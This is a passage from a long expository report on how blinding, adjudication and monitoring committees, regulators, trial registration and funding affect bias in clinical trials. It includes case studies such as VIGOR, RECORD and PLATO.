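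They also had to rely on published papers and letters to the researchers to decide who had been blinded. If a paper mentioned neither a placebo nor any blinding, they normally counted everyone in the trial as unblinded, and they did the same with unclear cases. Some of those assessors were probably blinded, and such mistakes make the two groups more alike and push the ratio towards 1.

The paired trials have a different weakness. They may not be typical, because few researchers assess patients twice, and those who do may have good reason to expect bias. Paired trials are better evidence than MetaBLIND that knowing the treatment can sway an assessor, but MetaBLIND is a reason to doubt that the effect is as large in the average trial. The two estimates, 0.71 and 1.01, also conflict less than they appear to, because an exaggeration of around 10% falls within both intervals.

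Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence on several trial safeguards and concluded that unblinded assessors substantially overestimate effects for subjective outcomes. Moustgaard and colleagues themselves recommend that trials keep using blinding until someone has repeated their study.

### Committees and hospital doctors

On average, blinded committees and hospital doctors report benefits of about the same size, although we might expect the committees to report smaller ones if unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits. Cochrane pooled 47 trials, with 275,078 patients, in which hospital doctors and a committee had judged the same subjective event. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04). However, this average combines three situations in which the results should, in theory, differ.

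| Hospital doctors | How the committee got its cases | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | All methods together | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Unblinded | Independently of the doctors | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
| Unblinded | From the doctors' reports | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |

The 35 trials with blinded doctors confirm fairly precisely that a committee changes little when doctors are blinded. In ten of the twelve trials with unblinded doctors, the committee saw only what those doctors had chosen to report, so it could not find events like the 20 unreported heart attacks in the earlier example.

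That leaves two trials in which a blinded committee found its own cases and the doctors knew the treatments. Their ratio of 0.76 is close to the figures from the paired assessors, although with only two trials the interval easily includes 1. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had left committee trials out of their review because committees often know the hospital's verdict or see only the events the hospital reports, so they do not provide a clean comparison.

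The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. Cochrane reports that the three groups differ by more than chance would readily explain (P = 0.03). *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) cites the same review with P = 0.07 for a link with blinding, which would miss the usual threshold of 0.05. The ratio of 1.11 in the ten trials is also slightly odd, because it means the unblinded doctors found a little less benefit than the committee. Doctors who simply withheld events from the treated group would produce a ratio near 1. The interval around 1.11 includes 1, so the difference may be due to chance.

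In POINT, where the hospitals were blinded, adjudication barely changed the estimated treatment effect. The committee counted 121 patients with a major event in the clopidogrel group, compared with the hospitals' 129, and 160 in the placebo group, compared with the hospitals' 170. Because the committee's count was about 6% lower in each group, the hazard ratio was nearly the same, at 0.75 by the committee's count and 0.76 by the hospitals'. Farrant and colleagues found that the committee and the hospitals agreed on 90.7% of these events.

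Other stroke trials gave similar results. Godolphin and colleagues report that the pooled ratio of treatment effects from committees and hospitals was 1.02 (0.95 to 1.10) in 14 trials where the main outcome was a stroke or a group of events including stroke. Committees and hospitals disagree when the question is vague enough. In the ENOS trial, they found nearly the same number of patients with serious adverse events, but agreed only 54% of the time on how likely the treatment was to have caused them.

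Some stroke trials are a harder test of the explanation, because the hospital staff could know the treatments and central assessors still judged nearly every surviving patient. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* (Sluis, de Jonge and colleagues, 2025) describes one such trial, PRECIOUS, which tested whether an anti-nausea drug, an antibiotic or paracetamol could prevent complications after a stroke. Local investigators filmed an interview with each patient and graded the patient's disability. Three blinded assessors then each graded it from the recording, and the trial used the middle grade.

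The local and central grades matched for 74.2% of the 1,117 patients, but the estimated treatment effects on the full disability scale were nearly the same. The estimates differed more when the outcome was only whether patients had died or become dependent on others. For that outcome, the odds ratio for the anti-nausea drug was 0.73 by the local grades and 0.84 by the central ones, and the antibiotic also looked somewhat better by the local grades. None of these effects was statistically significant.

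Sluis and colleagues do not claim that PRECIOUS shows central assessment is unnecessary, because none of the drugs worked and there was no effect to measure more precisely. Local investigators may also have expected little from three cheap, familiar drugs. And since the central assessors watched an interview conducted by a local investigator, any leading question could have affected both grades.

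### Tumour scans and missing results

Cancer trials should be a good place to look for biased assessment, because many are open-label, meaning that doctors and patients know which treatment the patient is getting, and the outcomes require judgement. Progression-free survival is the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, and the response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Local doctors usually judge both from scans. Regulators recommend that central reviewers read the same scans without knowing the treatment.

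Funada, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, compared local doctors' readings with central reviewers' and found only a small difference. For progression-free survival, the local doctors' hazard ratio divided by the central reviewers' was 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) across 92 reports. For the response rate, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09) across 74 reports. So the doctors exaggerated the delay in tumour growth by about 5% and did not measurably exaggerate tumour shrinkage.

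The true bias may be larger, because many trials made both readings and published only one. Among reports of trials that had used both kinds of assessor, 61.7% gave both results for progression-free survival and 54.4% for the response rate. Funada and colleagues sent 121 emails to the researchers of the other trials and received 15 replies. One reply contained the data they needed, and the other 14 researchers said they had no access to it.

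Companies funded 93% of the reports that Funada and colleagues analysed, and the researchers think a sponsor is unlikely to publish two readings that contradict each other. If so, the published pairs are the ones that happened to agree, and their average understates the bias. Funada and colleagues could not check this without the unpublished readings.

The way trials follow patients can also hide disagreement. If a local doctor decides that a patient's tumour has grown and the central reviewer disagrees, the doctor will probably change the treatment anyway. The analysis based on central review then stops following that patient, as if the patient had left the trial, so the central reviewer never records when the tumour did grow. This is called informative censoring, and Funada and colleagues warn that it can make the two sets of results look more alike than the judgements behind them. The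 reports confirmed that the central reviewers were blinded in 63% of cases and left this unclear in the rest.

Funada and colleagues at first took their results as a sign that open-label cancer trials do not need central reviewers. But because some trials did not publish both readings, they recommend keeping central reviewers until better evidence is available. That seems right, because a 5% bias is reassuring only if those trials are like the ones that published both.

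### PARAGON-HF and the strictness of the judge

Two blinded judges can reach different results in the same trial if one is stricter. Wandel and colleagues compared committees' judgements with those of hospital doctors in seven double-blind heart-failure and diabetes trials with 46,691 patients. The committees confirmed 88–99% of the cardiovascular deaths that doctors reported and 62–88% of the hospitalisations for heart failure, which are harder to define.

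Many of the rejected hospitalisations probably were for heart failure. In the trial PARADIGM-HF, 36.7% of patients died after a hospitalisation that the committee had confirmed and 36.4% died after one that it had rejected, compared with 14.2% of patients with no reported hospitalisation. Any hospital stay is a bad sign in such patients, so the similar death rates do not prove that the committee was wrong. But in a related trial, PARAGON-HF, the committee made nearly 92% of its rejections because the hospital's paperwork did not document the required signs, symptoms and treatment, often without finding any evidence against the doctor's diagnosis.

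PARAGON-HF compared the combination drug sacubitril/valsartan with valsartan alone in 4,822 patients. The main outcome was the number of cardiovascular deaths and hospitalisations for heart failure. The combination narrowly failed to show a benefit by the committee's count, but it did show one by the hospital doctors' count, and again when experts later rejudged the cases with looser criteria.

Neither the doctors nor the committee knew which drug a patient was taking, so bias towards the new drug does not explain the gap. The result was so close to the threshold that counting more or fewer doubtful cases could move it to the other side. A sponsor who could choose between the two counts after seeing them would have a second chance at a positive result, even if both judges were honest. Naming the judge and the criteria before the trial begins guards against this. Having an independent committee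 is not enough if the sponsor can still choose another count.

Wandel and colleagues argue that committees should give doctors the benefit of the doubt more often, and that some trials could do without central adjudication. They found that the doctors' reports gave a more precise estimate of the effect on hospitalisations, because strict committees reject genuine events along with false ones. Rejecting events also prolongs trials that must wait for a fixed number of confirmed events.

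These are reasonable arguments, but Novartis sponsored all seven trials, including PARAGON-HF, and employed seven of the sixteen authors. The company stands to gain from cheaper trials and from the more favourable count. The main finding, that committees rarely change the treatment effect in blinded trials, matches Cochrane's, but the case for looser criteria depends more on the company's own trials.

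### When adjudication is worth its cost

Adjudication committees are expensive for the number of outcomes they correct. Across nine stroke trials, Godolphin and colleagues estimated the total cost of adjudication at between about £2,700 and £136,000, with an average of £2,295 per corrected outcome. In a blinded trial, most of that money pays for corrections that do not change the estimated treatment effect.

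Godolphin and colleagues also used simulations to find out how many mistakes it would take to change a trial's conclusion. If the mistakes fell equally on both groups, assessors would have to misjudge 64.9% of the events in a trial of 5,000 patients where a fifth had an event. If the mistakes favoured one group, misjudging about 2% to 6% of patients would be enough.

Unblinded assessors can easily be that biased, judging by the paired trials, in which the net bias typically amounted to 3% of patients. The two figures come from different kinds of trial, and Godolphin and colleagues stress that no study of a real stroke trial has found a bias large enough to change the trial's conclusions. Still, the comparison suggests that paying experts to re-judge events from blinded hospitals adds little. A limited budget is better spent on blinding whoever makes the original judgement or, if that is impossible,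 on giving a blinded assessor access to every patient.

Trials also use committees for reasons that a treatment effect does not capture. A committee may notice events that hospitals failed to report, or sort deaths by cause. Farrant and colleagues add that it may reassure regulators and doctors who will use the results. Whether that reassurance is justified depends on the trial, since a committee provides it even in a blinded trial where it changes nothing.

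### Biased judgement and deliberate manipulation

These studies all measure differences in judgement, not deliberate gaming. If a hospital leaves a heart attack out of a patient's file, blinded and unblinded adjudicators will both conclude that it did not happen. If a sponsor writes a definition that excludes the most awkward cases, both will apply it faithfully. In either case the ratio of odds ratios will be close to 1, however badly someone has distorted the result. To detect such manipulation, an investigator has to look beyond the file, as critics and regulators tried to do in the disputed drug trials RECORD and PLATO.

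The comparisons also provide little evidence about who should employ or pay the judge. A committee usually differs from the hospital doctors in several ways, including its employer, its expertise and whether it knows which treatment each patient received. No study here held blinding constant and changed only who employed or paid the judge.

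## Disputed trials: case histories of adjudication and monitoring committees

Regulators, journalists and rival researchers have re-examined a few well-known trials by going back to the hospitals' own records or asking how the sponsor chose which results to publish. Some of these cases also show how data monitoring committees behave. Comparisons between hospital doctors and adjudicators don't cover this.

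These cases, like the accounting scandals, can show how a separate judge succeeds or fails but not how often, because people mostly remember trials where something went wrong or somebody claimed it had.

### How a monitoring committee works

In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Heart Institute proposed that a formal committee review a trial's results as they came in. Somebody had to watch for harm to patients, and the people who designed and ran the trial could not be fully objective about its early results.

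The sponsor or the steering committee appoints the members, who are mostly doctors from the relevant specialty, along with a biostatistician. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks sponsors to check candidates for intellectual as well as financial conflicts, since someone with strong views on the treatment may not review the data objectively.

The committee works from a written charter that sets out when members will meet, which data they will see, who may attend, what they may recommend and under what conditions they should recommend stopping the trial early. All members should agree to the charter before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. Members who have seen results by treatment group should not redesign the trial, because they could choose a new endpoint to fit the data.

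A typical review goes as follows:

1. An independent statistician, who is not a member of the committee, analyses the results so far and prepares a report in two parts. One part pools all the patients, and the other compares the treatment groups.
2. In an open session, the committee discusses the pooled part with the sponsor and the investigators. They cover practical matters such as slow recruitment and late data.
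3. In a closed session, only the members and the statistician look at the comparison between groups. Calling the groups A and B does not change this, because the FDA still counts such data as unblinded.
4. The committee sends the sponsor a recommendation, usually that the trial continue as designed. If it recommends a change, it releases only as much data as the sponsor needs to make a decision.
5. The sponsor accepts or declines the recommendation.

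The sponsor also benefits from not knowing the interim results. If another trial reports a new risk, the sponsor can change its own trial without anyone suspecting that the interim results influenced the change.

Testing the results repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive. If a drug does nothing and the committee tests for a benefit at five evenly spaced points, accepting a 5% risk of a false positive each time, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. The trial's statistical plan therefore sets stopping boundaries, which require much stronger evidence early on. With five looks, the commonly used O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the drug does nothing) below about 0.000005 at the first look and about 0.041 at the last. This keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%.

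Monitoring committees usually need less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. They can also recommend stopping for futility, when the trial is very unlikely to succeed even if it runs to the end. The FDA advises sponsors against giving these committees safety data alone, because they need to see a drug's benefits to weigh its risks properly.

A sponsor can decline the committee's advice, but the FDA may still learn of that advice. US rules require the sponsor to investigate whether a safety recommendation points to a risk that it must report to the FDA. The agency may also ask for the committee's records after the trial.

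The FDA published this draft in February 2024 to replace its 2006 guidance. Advarra, a company that sells services to trial sponsors, says in *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* that the draft is neither final nor in effect. If so, the 2006 guidance still stands, though neither version is binding.

### ILLUMINATE: better cholesterol and more deaths

Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise HDL cholesterol, often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it tend to have fewer heart attacks. In the ILLUMINATE trial, patients at high risk of heart disease took either torcetrapib with a statin or the statin alone. Torcetrapib raised HDL and lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, but more patients died in the torcetrapib group. In December 2006 the monitoring committee recommended stopping, and Pfizer ended both the trial and the drug's development.

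Pfizer had chosen the drug for its effect on cholesterol, while a separate committee monitored deaths in each group. Pfizer still had the final decision, and it followed the committee's advice. This is the clearest success among the five cases, but the choice of endpoint contributed as much as the committee did, because ILLUMINATE tracked deaths and heart attacks, not just changes in cholesterol.

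It also helped that recording a death requires almost no judgement. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure as well as HDL, so the deaths do not prove that raising HDL is useless. The drug may have harmed patients through another effect that cholesterol readings do not measure.

### VIGOR: heart attacks after the cut-off date

Merck's VIGOR trial compared the company's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, with the older drug naproxen in people with rheumatoid arthritis. As Merck had hoped, patients taking rofecoxib had fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds, but they also had more heart attacks.

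The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published the results in 2000. The article left out some heart attacks that happened late in the trial, all of them in patients taking rofecoxib. The cut-off date for counting cardiovascular events was earlier than the one for stomach problems, and these heart attacks happened between the two dates. When the journal's editors publicly criticised the omission in 2005, the researchers replied that they had set the cardiovascular cut-off date in advance.

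A monitoring board had followed the results by treatment group, but it did not control what went into the article. Judging each heart attack correctly would not have helped readers if the article left it out. The different cut-off dates should have been a warning sign whatever the reason for them, because they meant that the drug's benefits and harms were counted over different periods.

The board's chair also had financial ties to Merck. The board saw more cardiovascular problems in one group and let the trial continue, but we cannot tell whether the chair's ties affected the decision. A board with no ties might have done the same, since rofecoxib was preventing serious bleeds. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after another trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

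### AstraZeneca's vaccine: a board that contacted the government

In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had performed well in a large US trial. The trial's monitoring board, which had seen more recent data, wrote to the company and to US government agencies, objecting that the announcement relied on older data that made the vaccine look more effective. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the government institute that had organised the board, quickly made the concern public. Within days AstraZeneca published a revised estimate, which was slightly lower but still showed that the vaccine worked well.

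As in VIGOR, the company chose which data to announce. VIGOR's omission took about five years to become a public controversy, whereas AstraZeneca revised its figures within the week. The board could see the newer data itself, so it could recognise a selective figure. Because the government was involved, it could also complain to someone other than the sponsor. Most committees advise only the sponsor or its steering committee, in confidence.

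The correction was small, and the company had little chance of hiding the newer data for long, because regulators would have asked for it.

### RECORD: judging the same files again

Rosiglitazone is a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia. The RECORD trial tested whether it caused more heart disease than older drugs. Of its 4,447 patients, 2,220 added rosiglitazone to their treatment and 2,227 took two older drugs, metformin and a sulfonylurea. Patients and doctors knew which drugs each patient was taking, but a blinded committee judged the outcomes.

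Over an average of 5.5 years, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 on the older drugs went to hospital for cardiovascular disease or died of it. The hazard ratio was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Interim results published during the trial had already shown about twice the risk of heart failure with rosiglitazone.

Other studies had linked rosiglitazone to heart attacks, so in July 2010 the FDA asked outside advisers to review the evidence. Thomas Marciniak, a medical officer at the agency, had examined case records from the RECORD trial and considered them unreliable. He argued that the trial had not counted possible heart problems in some patients taking rosiglitazone. That year the FDA restricted the drug's use and ordered a new assessment of the trial.

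Lopes (2013), in *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes*, reports that the FDA required GSK to commission the assessment and that the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried it out. Duke's team was organisationally independent of GSK and searched for every death and every suspected heart attack and stroke without knowing which treatment patients had received. It was not financially independent, however, as Duke Health (2013) confirms that GSK paid for the work.

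The results hardly changed. For a combined outcome of cardiovascular or unexplained death, heart attack and stroke, the hazard ratio was 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17), compared with 0.93 (0.74 to 1.15) in the original data. For heart attacks alone it was 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59), compared with 1.14. For death from any cause, Duke found a ratio of 0.86. Mahaffey (2013) presents this as a direct comparison of two experienced adjudication groups. According to the conclusions quoted in NEJM (2013), further checks on the new data also agreed with the original results.

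This is good evidence that the first committee had not misjudged the files. It bears much less on Marciniak's objection, which was about the files themselves. Duke found some new information, but the extra follow-up came to 328 of 25,833 person-years, or about 1.3%. For everything else, both groups of judges depended largely on what unblinded doctors had recorded.

A few missing reports could substantially change the estimated risk. Duke counted 68 heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 60 on the older drugs, an increase in risk of 13%. If the doctors had failed to record ten more in the rosiglitazone group, the increase would be about 30%. There is no evidence that they missed ten, but if they had, two committees could still agree on 68 and 60. Even if the records were complete, the confidence interval for heart attacks would include a 59% increase.

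The FDA later lifted some of its restrictions, largely because of Duke's assessment. Researchers at Yale then analysed patient records that GSK had made available from 33 trials. They found 33% higher odds of a combined outcome of heart attack, heart failure and death, according to AJMC's *Deeper dive into rosiglitazone data reveals link to CV risk*. This does not contradict RECORD, since Yale's combined outcome included heart failure and Duke's did not. But Duke's combined outcome alone would not have shown the increase in heart failure that RECORD had found.

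### PLATO: a committee that found more heart attacks

AstraZeneca's PLATO trial compared the company's anti-clotting drug ticagrelor with the older clopidogrel in 18,624 patients with a heart attack or unstable angina. Within a year, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor and 11.7% on clopidogrel died of vascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke. Neither patients nor doctors were supposed to know which drug each patient was taking, and a blinded committee of 51 experts reviewed more than 10,000 events.

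As well as the hospitals' reports, the PLATO trial's adjudication committee investigated blood-test results that suggested a heart attack, to find cases the hospitals had missed. *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* (Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the committee found such a case, the hospital had to agree to register the event before the committee could judge it.

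In *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial*, an investigation for *The BMJ*, Doshi (2024) confirmed from FDA records that this process increased the number of heart attacks recorded on clopidogrel but not on ticagrelor. The committee's own figures look different. In *Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication*, Mahaffey, Held and colleagues (2014) reported more heart attacks by both the hospitals' count and the committee's, and an increase in both groups.

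| Source and type of count | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi: hospitals | 504 | 548 |
| Doshi: committee | 504 | 593 |
| Mahaffey and colleagues: hospitals, all heart attacks | 580 | 618 |
| Mahaffey and colleagues: committee, all heart attacks | 610 | 689 |

Doshi's figures for the committee match the number of heart attacks that Mahaffey and colleagues say contributed to the trial's main result, so his figures for the hospitals probably cover a similar subset. Among all heart attacks, the committee added a net 30 to the ticagrelor group and 71 to the clopidogrel group, which is still uneven but less striking than the none and 45 in Doshi's figures. The hazard ratio for heart attacks was 0.88 (0.78 to 1.00) by the hospitals' count, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and 0.84 (0.75 to 0.95) by the committee's.

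An honest committee could produce some of this difference. If ticagrelor really prevents heart attacks, a more thorough search will find more missed cases on clopidogrel. With a hazard ratio of 0.84, we would expect about 46 of the 101 extra heart attacks on ticagrelor and 55 on clopidogrel. A split of 30 to 71 would be very unlikely by chance if the committee had only added cases. But it also rejected some, so these are net figures. If it added and rejected several hundred cases, the difference would be much less surprising.

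Doshi also found that, of 20 patients whose cause of death the committee could not agree on, 17 had taken clopidogrel and three ticagrelor. If each death had been equally likely to come from either group, a split this uneven would occur about one time in 400. The final classification changed whether six deaths counted towards the main result, each time in ticagrelor's favour. Doshi raises the possibility that someone knew which drug the patients had taken. The pattern justifies an inquiry but is weak proof, because people who search a large dataset for anomalies will find some by chance.

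Serebruany and colleagues claimed that adjudication inflated ticagrelor's benefit enough to win approval. They counted 211 disagreements among the 1,878 events in the main result, of which 139 favoured ticagrelor and 72 clopidogrel. Across all types of event, however, disagreements were nearly balanced, with 2,706 favouring ticagrelor and 2,535 clopidogrel. Their statistics also contain obvious errors. For heart attacks, they give a hazard ratio of 2.31 with a confidence interval of 2.79 to 43.94, which does not include the estimate. Serebruany had sued AstraZeneca over the trial in 2012, so he is not neutral.

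#### Who checked the hospitals

Site monitoring also raised concerns. Monitors visit hospitals or check their data remotely to make sure that the records are accurate. AstraZeneca monitored most PLATO sites itself and hired contract research organisations for the others. In the four countries where contractors did all the monitoring (Georgia, Israel, Russia and the United States), ticagrelor did worse than clopidogrel. In the United States, patients on ticagrelor had a 27% higher risk of the main outcome.

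This could mean that the company's monitors let biased data through, but nobody assigned the monitors to countries at random. AstraZeneca blamed the high doses of aspirin that American doctors prescribed, and chance is another possible explanation. The outside monitors were organisationally separate from AstraZeneca, but the company paid them.

The trial's leaders answered the criticism by citing an analysis by "two senior academic statisticians", who saw no reason to suspect the monitoring. Doshi points out that the analysis did not directly compare the main result at company-monitored and outside-monitored sites. He also found that its lead author, Kevin Carroll, had been AstraZeneca's chief statistician and had presented PLATO to the FDA's advisers for the company. The published analysis called him an independent consultant. Carroll told Doshi that he had disposed of all his financial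 interests in AstraZeneca before submitting the analysis, and that comparing the two groups of sites made no sense.

Some of the underlying records may also have been wrong. An investigator in South-East Asia was almost certain that no PLATO patient had died at their site, but the data AstraZeneca gave the FDA included four deaths there. The NEJM article on PLATO reported 905 deaths, but an internal company report listed 983. Of the 78 deaths missing from the article, 33 occurred after the follow-up period and 45 came to light after the patients had withdrawn their consent.

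#### The reply and the regulator

The US Department of Justice opened an investigation in 2013 and closed it in August 2014. It later told Doshi that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit" for the government to join Serebruany's lawsuit. PLATO's academic leaders replied in a statement under The BMJ's *US lawyers investigate trial that secured license for AstraZeneca’s antiplatelet drug* (2013). They said the decision should remove any remaining doubts about the trial, and pointed to their published analyses and to ticagrelor's approval in over 100 countries. The statement does not discuss the heart-attack counts. They disclosed institutional grants from AstraZeneca.

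*Review of the accumulated PLATO documentation supports reliable and consistent superiority* (Wallentin, Becker and colleagues, 2014) also defended the trial against two other critics. But ten years later, neither the trial's two chairmen nor the committee's responded to Doshi's questions. A decision not to join a lawsuit is also a weak test of a trial's accuracy, because data can be unreliable without fraud.

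Marciniak reviewed the application for the FDA and recommended rejecting it. He thought the data problems were so serious that, at best, the poor American results showed ticagrelor's real effect. Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Brilinta Review Sparks War Of Words Between FDA Cardio-Renal Division’s Marciniak, Stockbridge* records a forceful response from the director of his division. The agency's outside advisers had voted 7 to 1 for approval, and the FDA approved the drug in 2011.

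The same experts appear on different sides of these disputes. Kenneth Mahaffey led Duke's reassessment of RECORD and co-chaired the PLATO committee, while Marciniak criticised both trials and later joined Serebruany as a co-author. A regulator who wants a fresh opinion may therefore have few experienced people to choose from, though this overlap does not show that any of them judged unfairly.

Later studies have not settled the question. Several trials failed to confirm ticagrelor's advantage. In one of them, whose patients were mostly Japanese, 9.0% of those on ticagrelor had the main outcome, compared with 6.3% on clopidogrel. The cardiologist Eric Bates, who helped write the US treatment guidelines, wants to reconsider the drug's place in them but sees no reason to challenge PLATO. He thinks better preventive treatment and wider use of balloon procedures and stents have since left less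 for the drug to improve. Uppsala University's *Natural experimental evidence supports the real-world effectiveness of ticagrelor* (2025) reports a reply to Doshi from two researchers who defend the drug with evidence gathered outside trials.

The FDA's advisers had urged the agency to require another trial in American patients after approval. The FDA had the legal power to require one, but instead asked AstraZeneca for a more detailed analysis of the aspirin explanation. A new trial would have produced new records, which further review of PLATO's files could not.

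## Studies of rules that force independence: regulators, trial registration and paid auditors

Unlike an adjudication or monitoring committee, a regulator can refuse to let a company sell a drug. Rules that bind a whole industry are easier to study than single committees because researchers can compare trials from before and after a rule took effect, trials with different funders, or factories with and without the rule.

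### What a regulator can do that a committee cannot

A regulator can object to a trial's endpoint before the trial begins. A US company may ask the FDA to assess the protocol of a late-stage trial, including its endpoint and statistical plan. If the agency agrees in writing, it can withdraw that agreement only for limited reasons, such as a serious scientific problem that emerges after the trial has begun. The agreement also limits the company, which can't switch to a more favourable endpoint afterwards without the agency noticing.

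After the trial, the company sends the FDA data on individual patients, and the agency's statisticians run their own analyses. The European Medicines Agency has mostly relied on companies' analyses and only began a pilot project to analyse such data itself in 2022.

Inspectors can visit a hospital and compare the submitted data with the original medical records. They may find a heart attack that never reached the committee's file, but they visit few hospitals. In 2007 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005.

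Companies take the FDA's objections seriously because the agency often initially rejects applications. In a 2014 study of 302 new drug applications, Leonard Sacks and other FDA staff found that the agency approved half at the first attempt and nearly three-quarters eventually. In 20 of the 151 initial refusals, the FDA objected that the endpoint did not reflect a meaningful benefit to patients.

The sponsor still runs the trial. It also pays the FDA more than $4 million to review a new drug, and such fees cover well over half of the agency's spending on drug review. However, the sponsor owes the fee whatever the FDA decides, and it can't apply to a more lenient agency if it wants to sell the drug in the United States. The FDA therefore relies on the industry for money but doesn't have to satisfy any one company to get it, although it negotiates the fee programme with the industry every five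 years.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Researchers who register a trial declare its main outcome in a public database before they publish the results. The same people still run the trial and judge its results, but they can no longer measure ten outcomes and then present the most successful one as the one they had planned to measure. A 1997 US law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, and many leading medical journals later refused to publish unregistered trials.

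*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trials from before and after this change. It covered 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had been registered before publication, and only two (8%) showed a significant benefit.

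Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the declared main outcome. If researchers had been able to present that measure as the main outcome instead, the share of positive trials could have been close to the earlier 57%.

The kind of endpoint also changed. More than half of the earlier trials used a proxy such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, while most of the later ones counted events such as deaths and heart attacks. One early success showed that the diet-drug combination fen-phen helped people lose weight, but fenfluramine, one of its two ingredients, left the market in 1997 after doctors linked it to heart-valve damage. Proxies are easier to improve, so the change in endpoints could in principle explain the decline even if registration had no effect. Kaplan and Irvin list every trial's endpoint, so we can sort the trials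 and check.

| Main outcome | Benefit, published before 2000 | Benefit, published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Proxies | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

A few trials are hard to classify, but the shift in endpoints explains little of the decline in success. If the later trials had succeeded as often as earlier ones with the same kind of endpoint, 13 of the 25 would have found a benefit.

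Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

- The later trials might have compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos. But 60% of the earlier trials used a placebo and 64% of the later ones did.
- Journals might have become more willing to publish disappointing results. But researchers nearly always publish trials this large.
- Companies had fewer promising new heart drugs. But nearly all the trials tested treatments that had already looked promising in earlier studies.
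- Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule this out.
- The institute became more involved. Outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier trials, whereas the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later ones.

The institute's involvement makes the effect of registration harder to isolate, because it changed who ran the trials at about the same time. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, so they probably registered when they were already under way. Registration could still have restrained how these researchers reported their results, but it came too late to influence the trials' design.

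Deaths from any cause provide a partial check, because researchers have little freedom in how they count them. Treatment significantly reduced deaths in five of the earlier trials and in at most one of the later ones. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). If it is real, something besides the choice of outcome must have changed. Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show that registration caused the decline.

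The share of trials without a significant main result can also change without a new rule. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials published in four leading journals after those journals began to require registration. The share rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025. The first figure comes from only five trials, so the rise means little, but it illustrates why a before-and-after comparison needs more than two periods.

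### Trials that companies fund

Companies that fund trials of their own products tend to report better results than other funders do. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers, which compared more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked (1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 40 of every 100 trials with other funders found that a product worked, about 51 of every 100 company-funded trials would. There was too little evidence on harms to tell whether those results differed.

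The conclusions of company-funded trials also matched their own results 0.83 times as often as those of other trials did (0.70 to 0.98). Accurate adjudication cannot prevent this mismatch, just as it could not prevent heart attacks from being left out of the VIGOR paper.

Company-funded trials had more favourable results than other trials, and poor methods, at least of the kind reviewers normally check, do not explain the difference. Cochrane found no sign that company-funded trials were worse at assigning patients to groups, following them up or reporting the planned outcomes. They had adequate blinding more often than other trials, with a ratio of 1.25.

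*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined trials that compared statins with other drugs and found a link between funding and findings that remained after statistical adjustment for blinding, sample size and other factors. Among industry-funded trials, the odds of a result favouring the tested drug were 20 times higher when its maker paid than when another company did, and the odds of a favourable conclusion were 35 times higher. These estimates are very imprecise (4 to 93 for results and 7 to 168 for conclusions), but even the low ends are large. Adequately blinded trials were less likely to favour the tested drug, so blinding seems to have helped without removing the link.

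Company-funded trials may report more favourable results because a company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. A company may also fund a trial only when it has good reason to expect success, so some of the difference between company-funded and other trials may not be bias. Cochrane concludes that sponsorship leads to more favourable results, but these comparisons cannot prove that sponsorship is the cause, because nobody assigned funders to trials at random.

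The heart trials suggest that company funding may influence a trial's results less when someone else is in charge. Companies contributed funds or free drugs to 23 of Kaplan and Irvin's 25 later trials, and nearly all of these found no benefit. A public institute was the main funder and often helped to run them. However, free drugs are a small contribution compared with paying for a whole trial, so this is a weak test.

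### Auditors in Gujarat

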